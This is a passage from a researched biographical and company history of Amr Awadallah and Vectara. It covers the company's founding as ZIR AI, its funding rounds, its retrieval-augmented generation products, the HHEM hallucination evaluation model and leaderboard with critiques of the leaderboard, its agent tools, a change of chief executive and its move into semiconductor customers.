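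| Sagetap | Founded after the three worked together at Google | Co-founder and chief executive |

The company must have been founded before 2022, because it had a product in May 2021. The 2022 date in *Draft:Amr Awadallah* probably comes from the launch under the new name. The most likely founding year is 2020, because Shafaat left Google that year and a service of this kind would have taken some months to build. A certificate of incorporation would settle the date.

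Zonebourse probably has the year right but Awadallah's title wrong, because ZIR AI's own announcement names Ahmad as chief executive in May 2021. Sagetap's account that the three decided to found the company after working together at Google fits Ahmad and Shafaat better than Awadallah, who stayed at Google until July 2021. It could be loosely true if all three planned the company together and Awadallah joined later.

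It is unclear when Awadallah joined the company. He became chief executive between the May 2021 announcement and the 2022 award entry, most likely after he left Google. He may have been an adviser or shareholder before that, but no available record shows it. Companies sometimes give the title of co-founder to someone who joins early and takes a leading role, so the title doesn't prove that he was there at the start.

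### From ZIR AI to Vectara

The company launched publicly as Vectara on October 12, 2022. Its press release did not mention the old name (Vectara, 2022), but VentureBeat reported that day that ZIR AI was emerging under the new name from "stealth", a period of working without publicity. The company may have changed its legal name earlier. It had not been strictly secret, since it had issued a press release about its search service 17 months before the launch.

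Awadallah was now chief executive, Ahmad chief technology officer and Shafaat chief architect. Vectara also announced $20 million in seed funding. It called its search service its "first product", although the description closely matches ZIR Semantic Search. Vectara had probably developed the same service further and was now selling it more widely. A free edition allowed 15,000 queries a month, and a paid one was meant for large websites.

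Awadallah told VentureBeat that his career had taught him never to build technology for its own sake. The founders could have used the neural network for several purposes, and they chose search because almost every organisation has trouble with it. His case for the product resembled the one for Cloudera. He said in the press release that until recently only the largest organisations, with deep expertise in machine learning, could use this technology, and that Vectara would offer it to ordinary developers. The new name presumably comes from the vectors that the search depends on.

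## Vectara, 2022 to 2026: company statements and a public test of hallucination

OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after Vectara's launch, and people soon got used to asking questions and reading written answers. At the time, Vectara sold a search service that returned passages from a customer's documents. Under Awadallah as chief executive, it added language models that wrote answers from those passages, then tools that checked the answers. By 2025 it was selling AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. Most of the evidence for these years comes from Vectara itself, so it is good evidence of what the company sold and when, but much weaker evidence of how well the products worked.

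### Funding

Vectara raised $53.5 million in two rounds. Published totals differ because the company announced its seed round twice. According to Exa's *How Much Did Vectara Raise?*, the $28.5 million announced in May 2023 included the $20 million from October 2022, so only $8.5 million was new.

| Announced | Round | New money | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Seed, first part | $20 million | Race Capital |
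| May 2023 | Seed, completed at $28.5 million | $8.5 million | Race Capital |
| July 2024 | Series A | $25 million | FPV Ventures and Race Capital |
| Total | | $53.5 million | |

An older version of Exa's listing gives $73.5 million in three rounds, which is what you get by counting the first $20 million twice.

Vectara's $25 million Series A in 2024 is its best-documented funding round. SiliconANGLE reported it on July 16 in *Vectara raises $25M, debuts new RAG-optimized Mockingbird model* (2024). Silicon Legal Strategy, the law firm for co-lead investor FPV Ventures, confirmed the amount and named the investors in *SLS Client FPV Ventures Co-Leads Vectara's $25M Series A Round*. Six other investors took part, including Samsung Next. FinSMEs reported that FPV co-founder Pegah Ebrahimi would join Vectara's board and that the company planned to expand in Australia, Europe, the Middle East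 and Africa.

Vectara was a far smaller business than Cloudera, with about 33 employees in August 2025, according to Exa's *Vectara Executives* (2025).

### From search to written answers

A language model can usually answer only from its training data, as SiliconANGLE explained in its report on the funding. That data doesn't include a company's private manuals or last week's price list. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question.

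Suppose a factory's 300-page manual says, "Change the X2 pump's filter every 500 hours. In dusty conditions, change it every 200 hours." A technician asks how often to change the filter. A typical system works in six steps.

1. Split: Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the manual into passages of a few sentences each. If a cut falls between the two sentences about the filter, the exception for dusty conditions ends up in a different passage, and the answer may leave it out.
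2. Encode: A neural network turns each passage into a vector, as in Vectara's original search service.
3. Retrieve: The software fetches the passages nearest to the technician's question, perhaps 50 of them. Many systems add keyword matches for names such as "X2".
4. Re-rank: A slower network picks the best five of the 50.
5. Generate: The software sends the question and the five passages to a language model, with instructions to answer only from the passages and to cite them.
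6. Check: Another model compares the answer with the passages and scores how well they support it.

If the third step misses the right passage, the language model may ignore its instructions and write a plausible figure from its training, such as 1,000 hours. The last step can catch this because none of the passages contains that figure. But if the manual is out of date, the technician will get the wrong answer even when all six steps work.

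Vectara built its own models for several of these steps. Boomerang, its model for encoding text, dates to September 2023, according to headlines collected by Parsers VC, a site that tracks start-ups. Mockingbird, a language model for writing the answers, followed at the time of the 2024 funding. Customers can also use models from other companies.

On its *About us* page, Vectara claims to have pioneered RAG. The company was certainly early in selling RAG as a ready-made service, but researchers at Facebook and two universities had introduced the method under that name in 2020, when ZIR AI was only starting out.

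### The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model

On November 6, 2023, Vectara released a model for the checking step and let anyone download it. According to a guide Vectara published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company named it the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) after Simon Hughes, a colleague who died that month.

HHEM takes two texts, a source and something written from it, and gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the source supports the second text. HHEM does not check either text against outside information, so the score does not measure whether either is true. AI Engineer's *Enterprise Deep Research*, a conference page with a profile of Vectara, describes what HHEM measures as consistency with the evidence supplied "rather than universal truth".

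An example shows the difference. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911. Suppose a language model has to summarise a short article about her, and one version of the article contains a misprint.

| The article | The summary | True? | Supported? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the physics prize in 1903." | "Curie won the physics prize in 1903." | Yes | Yes | Pass |
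| "Curie won the physics prize in 1903." | "Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911." | Yes | No | Hallucination |
| "Curie won the physics prize in 1905." | "Curie won the physics prize in 1905." | No | Yes | Pass |

The second summary is true, but it fails because 1911 does not appear in the article. A company that wants answers from its own documents has good reason to be this strict. If a model adds a fact about a pump from its training data, the technician can't trace it to the manual, and the next such addition may be false.

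Vectara has updated HHEM several times. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, version 2.0, released in April 2024, handled English, French and German and supplied the Factual Consistency Score that Vectara's customers see beside an answer. The company later released version 2.1 in two forms, one of them open. AI Engineer reports more than 100,000 downloads of HHEM by April 2024, and AI CERTs reports more than two million by October 2024. Automated programs often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of users was probably much smaller.

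### The leaderboard

Vectara also publishes a leaderboard that uses HHEM to compare language models. Each model summarises the same set of articles. HHEM then scores each summary against its article, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

The rate counts summaries, so one with a single invented date can count as much as one with five invented people. It also applies only to summarizing, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that a model gets one in ten ordinary questions wrong.

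The latest available figures are from May 2026. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* dates the last update to May 11, and CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* copied these rates, among others, from that month's leaderboard:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 10.6% |
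| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 12.0% |

With about 7,700 articles, chance alone can move a rate of 10 percent by more than half a point in either direction, so small gaps in this table, such as the one between Haiku and GLM-5, mean little. The gap between Haiku and Opus is too large to be due to chance. Opus has the higher rate, though a buyer might expect the opposite because it is Anthropic's larger and more capable model. A model with more background knowledge may add more of it, like the chemistry prize in the example, but the rates alone can't confirm this.

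Older scores are not comparable with these. Until late 2025, Vectara tested models on an easier set of short documents, and a model called Finix led in August 2025 with a rate of 0.6 percent, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. That November, Vectara switched to the current articles, which run from 50 to 24,000 words and cover science and technology as well as news. Finix's rate was 1.8 percent in March 2026, but the increase does not necessarily mean the model had become worse, because both the articles and the version of HHEM had changed.

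Critics had found other problems soon after the first release. ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard* pointed out that a model could score very well by copying sentences from the article, since copied sentences are always consistent with it. Vectara's leaderboard now lists the average length of each model's summaries and the share of articles it summarised. Readers could use these figures to spot a model that refuses difficult articles, but not one that copies well-chosen sentences.

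ThePrompt also objected that one AI model was judging another. This is the more serious problem, because the judge's mistakes affect the reported rates. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model writes 1,000 summaries and 60 of them contain something unsupported. HHEM catches 48 of these but also wrongly flags 47 of the 940 good ones. The leaderboard would show a rate of 9.5 percent instead of 6 percent, and nearly half of the flagged summaries would be fine. In an actual test on summaries chosen to be hard, even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Vectara's researchers have since developed another method, in which a language model judges each summary using examples that people have marked.

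### Measuring the problem and selling the remedy

Vectara sells software to reduce hallucinations, so its sales benefit when its test shows high hallucination rates for well-known models. It also chooses the test's articles, the threshold of 0.5 and the judge. None of this shows that Vectara has skewed the rankings, but a customer would be right to want an independent check.

The usual reply, that anyone can download HHEM and run it on their own texts to find its errors, was good in 2023 but is weaker now. The articles are private, and according to DEV.co, the current leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a closed commercial product, while the newest version that outsiders can download is HHEM-2.1-Open.

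Keeping the articles private makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer mean much. The case for keeping the judge closed is mainly commercial. Outsiders can still check the ranking by running the open version on a few hundred documents and seeing whether the models come out in roughly the same order, but they cannot reproduce the published rates.

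### Awadallah on hallucination and agents

Awadallah argued publicly that companies should deal with hallucination by building controls around the language model. When Vectara introduced Mockingbird in 2024, he said in the announcement that Mockingbird would let regulated industries "leverage reliable AI solutions with confidence". His biography at FPV Ventures lists hallucinations first among business risks that also include security leaks, bias and copyright infringement.

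By 2025 he was applying the same argument to agents. In May, Vectara launched the Hallucination Corrector, which detects and rewrites unsupported statements in an answer. In December, it followed with the Tool Validator, which checks an agent's plan before the agent acts. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to change a delivery address, and the agent plans to look up the order and issue a refund. The validator flags the refund as irrelevant and suggests the missing tool for editing addresses. The agent then makes a new plan and carries it out, and the system logs the correction.

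In the announcement, Vectara (2025) quoted Awadallah as saying that many organisations had learned that agents could hardly deliver on their promises without an overarching "operating system" for accuracy, reliability and security. Eva Nahari, then chief product officer, added that a mistaken action can do more harm than a wrong answer, because it might start a payment or change a customer's record. In Vectara's own tests of common open-source software for building agents, agents chose the right tools roughly 5 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the task and setup.

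The argument about actions is sound, but Awadallah's claims for the product are harder to accept. He cited an MIT report that 95 percent of companies' AI projects fail, and said the validator removes major factors behind those failures. He did not say how many of the projects failed because an agent chose the wrong tool, and projects can also fail because they cost too much or nobody uses them.

### The change of chief executive

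That announcement, dated December 11, 2025, is the last firmly dated company statement cited here that calls Awadallah chief executive. The programme for HumanX, a technology conference held in San Francisco from April 6 to 9, 2026, also gave him that title in its entry for an April 8 session. Organisers often write such entries months ahead, so the entry is weaker evidence that he still held the post in April.

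Listings from August 2026 onwards name Tallat Shafaat, the co-founder who had been chief architect, as chief executive. An undated customer story about Broadcom on Vectara's website confirms the change, quoting him as "Chief Executive Officer, Vectara". The handover therefore happened between December 2025 and August 2026, and probably after early April if the HumanX programme was up to date.

Neither Vectara nor Awadallah appears to have announced when or why he stopped being chief executive, and his present role is unknown. Exa's *Vectara Executives* (2026), dated December 1, does not list him among its eight key executives. It also omits Ahmad, the third founder, and does not cover the whole board, so Awadallah could still be a director or an adviser. FPV's undated biography still lists him as chief executive, presumably because nobody has updated it.

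Exa's list includes some people with ties to Awadallah's earlier career. Joe Lee, who runs sales, and Justin Hayes, who runs field engineering, both worked at Cloudera. Ofer Mendelevitch, the head of developer relations, argued for schema-on-read in 2013.

### Customers and the turn to chip companies

Vectara's early customers included a laundry start-up, a drug developer and an organisation that represents families of people in care. In a post from mid-2026, Vectara named Compass, Aon, SanDisk and Broadcom as users. AI Engineer lists SanDisk and the chip company Altera as new customers that year.

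By then the company was concentrating on semiconductors. It joined SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, on April 23, 2026, and listed "Semiconductor" as its primary industry. In December Vectara's home page had the heading "Enterprise AI Platform for Semiconductor". The company also offers models it has trained on chip-industry material, including a version of Mockingbird that handles images as well as text.

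Chip companies are a plausible market for this kind of product. Vectara's *Intelligent agents for every stage of the chip lifecycle* gives the example of an engineer who has to work out why a part failed from test results, bench data and earlier failure reports kept in separate systems. An agent could find similar cases and cite the reports. Chip designs are also valuable secrets, and Vectara can install its software on a customer's own computers with no outside connection.

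Vectara describes Broadcom in more detail than any other customer. Broadcom chose Vectara for customer support in August 2025 and later used it for chip engineering too. The results below are all company claims, and Vectara's notes show that they come from different kinds of test.

| Vectara's claim about Broadcom | Basis given by Vectara |
|---|---|
| Three times as many support requests resolved without a human agent | Results from Broadcom's support portal |
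| Engineering work more than 30 percent faster | Pilot through to production |
| Internal information found 50 percent faster | Pilot of a chatbot |
| Hallucination rate below 1 percent | Vectara's own testing at Broadcom |

The first claim gives no starting point. A rise from 5 to 15 percent and one from 30 to 90 percent would both triple the figure, but the larger rise would matter far more to Broadcom. On its home page, Vectara also describes a 30 percent cut in Broadcom's failure analysis time. If this refers to the same work as the second claim, the two figures don't quite match, since work that goes 30 percent faster takes only about 23 percent less time.

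The last claim is not directly comparable with the leaderboard, where well-known models have hallucination rates of around 10 percent. The leaderboard tests summaries of Vectara's private articles, while the Broadcom figure comes from a system with added correction, working on Broadcom's documents. Measuring how much Vectara's software helps would require running the same questions on the same documents with and without it. Vectara has not published such a comparison for Broadcom, though Alan Davidson, Broadcom's chief information officer, endorses the product in the customer story.
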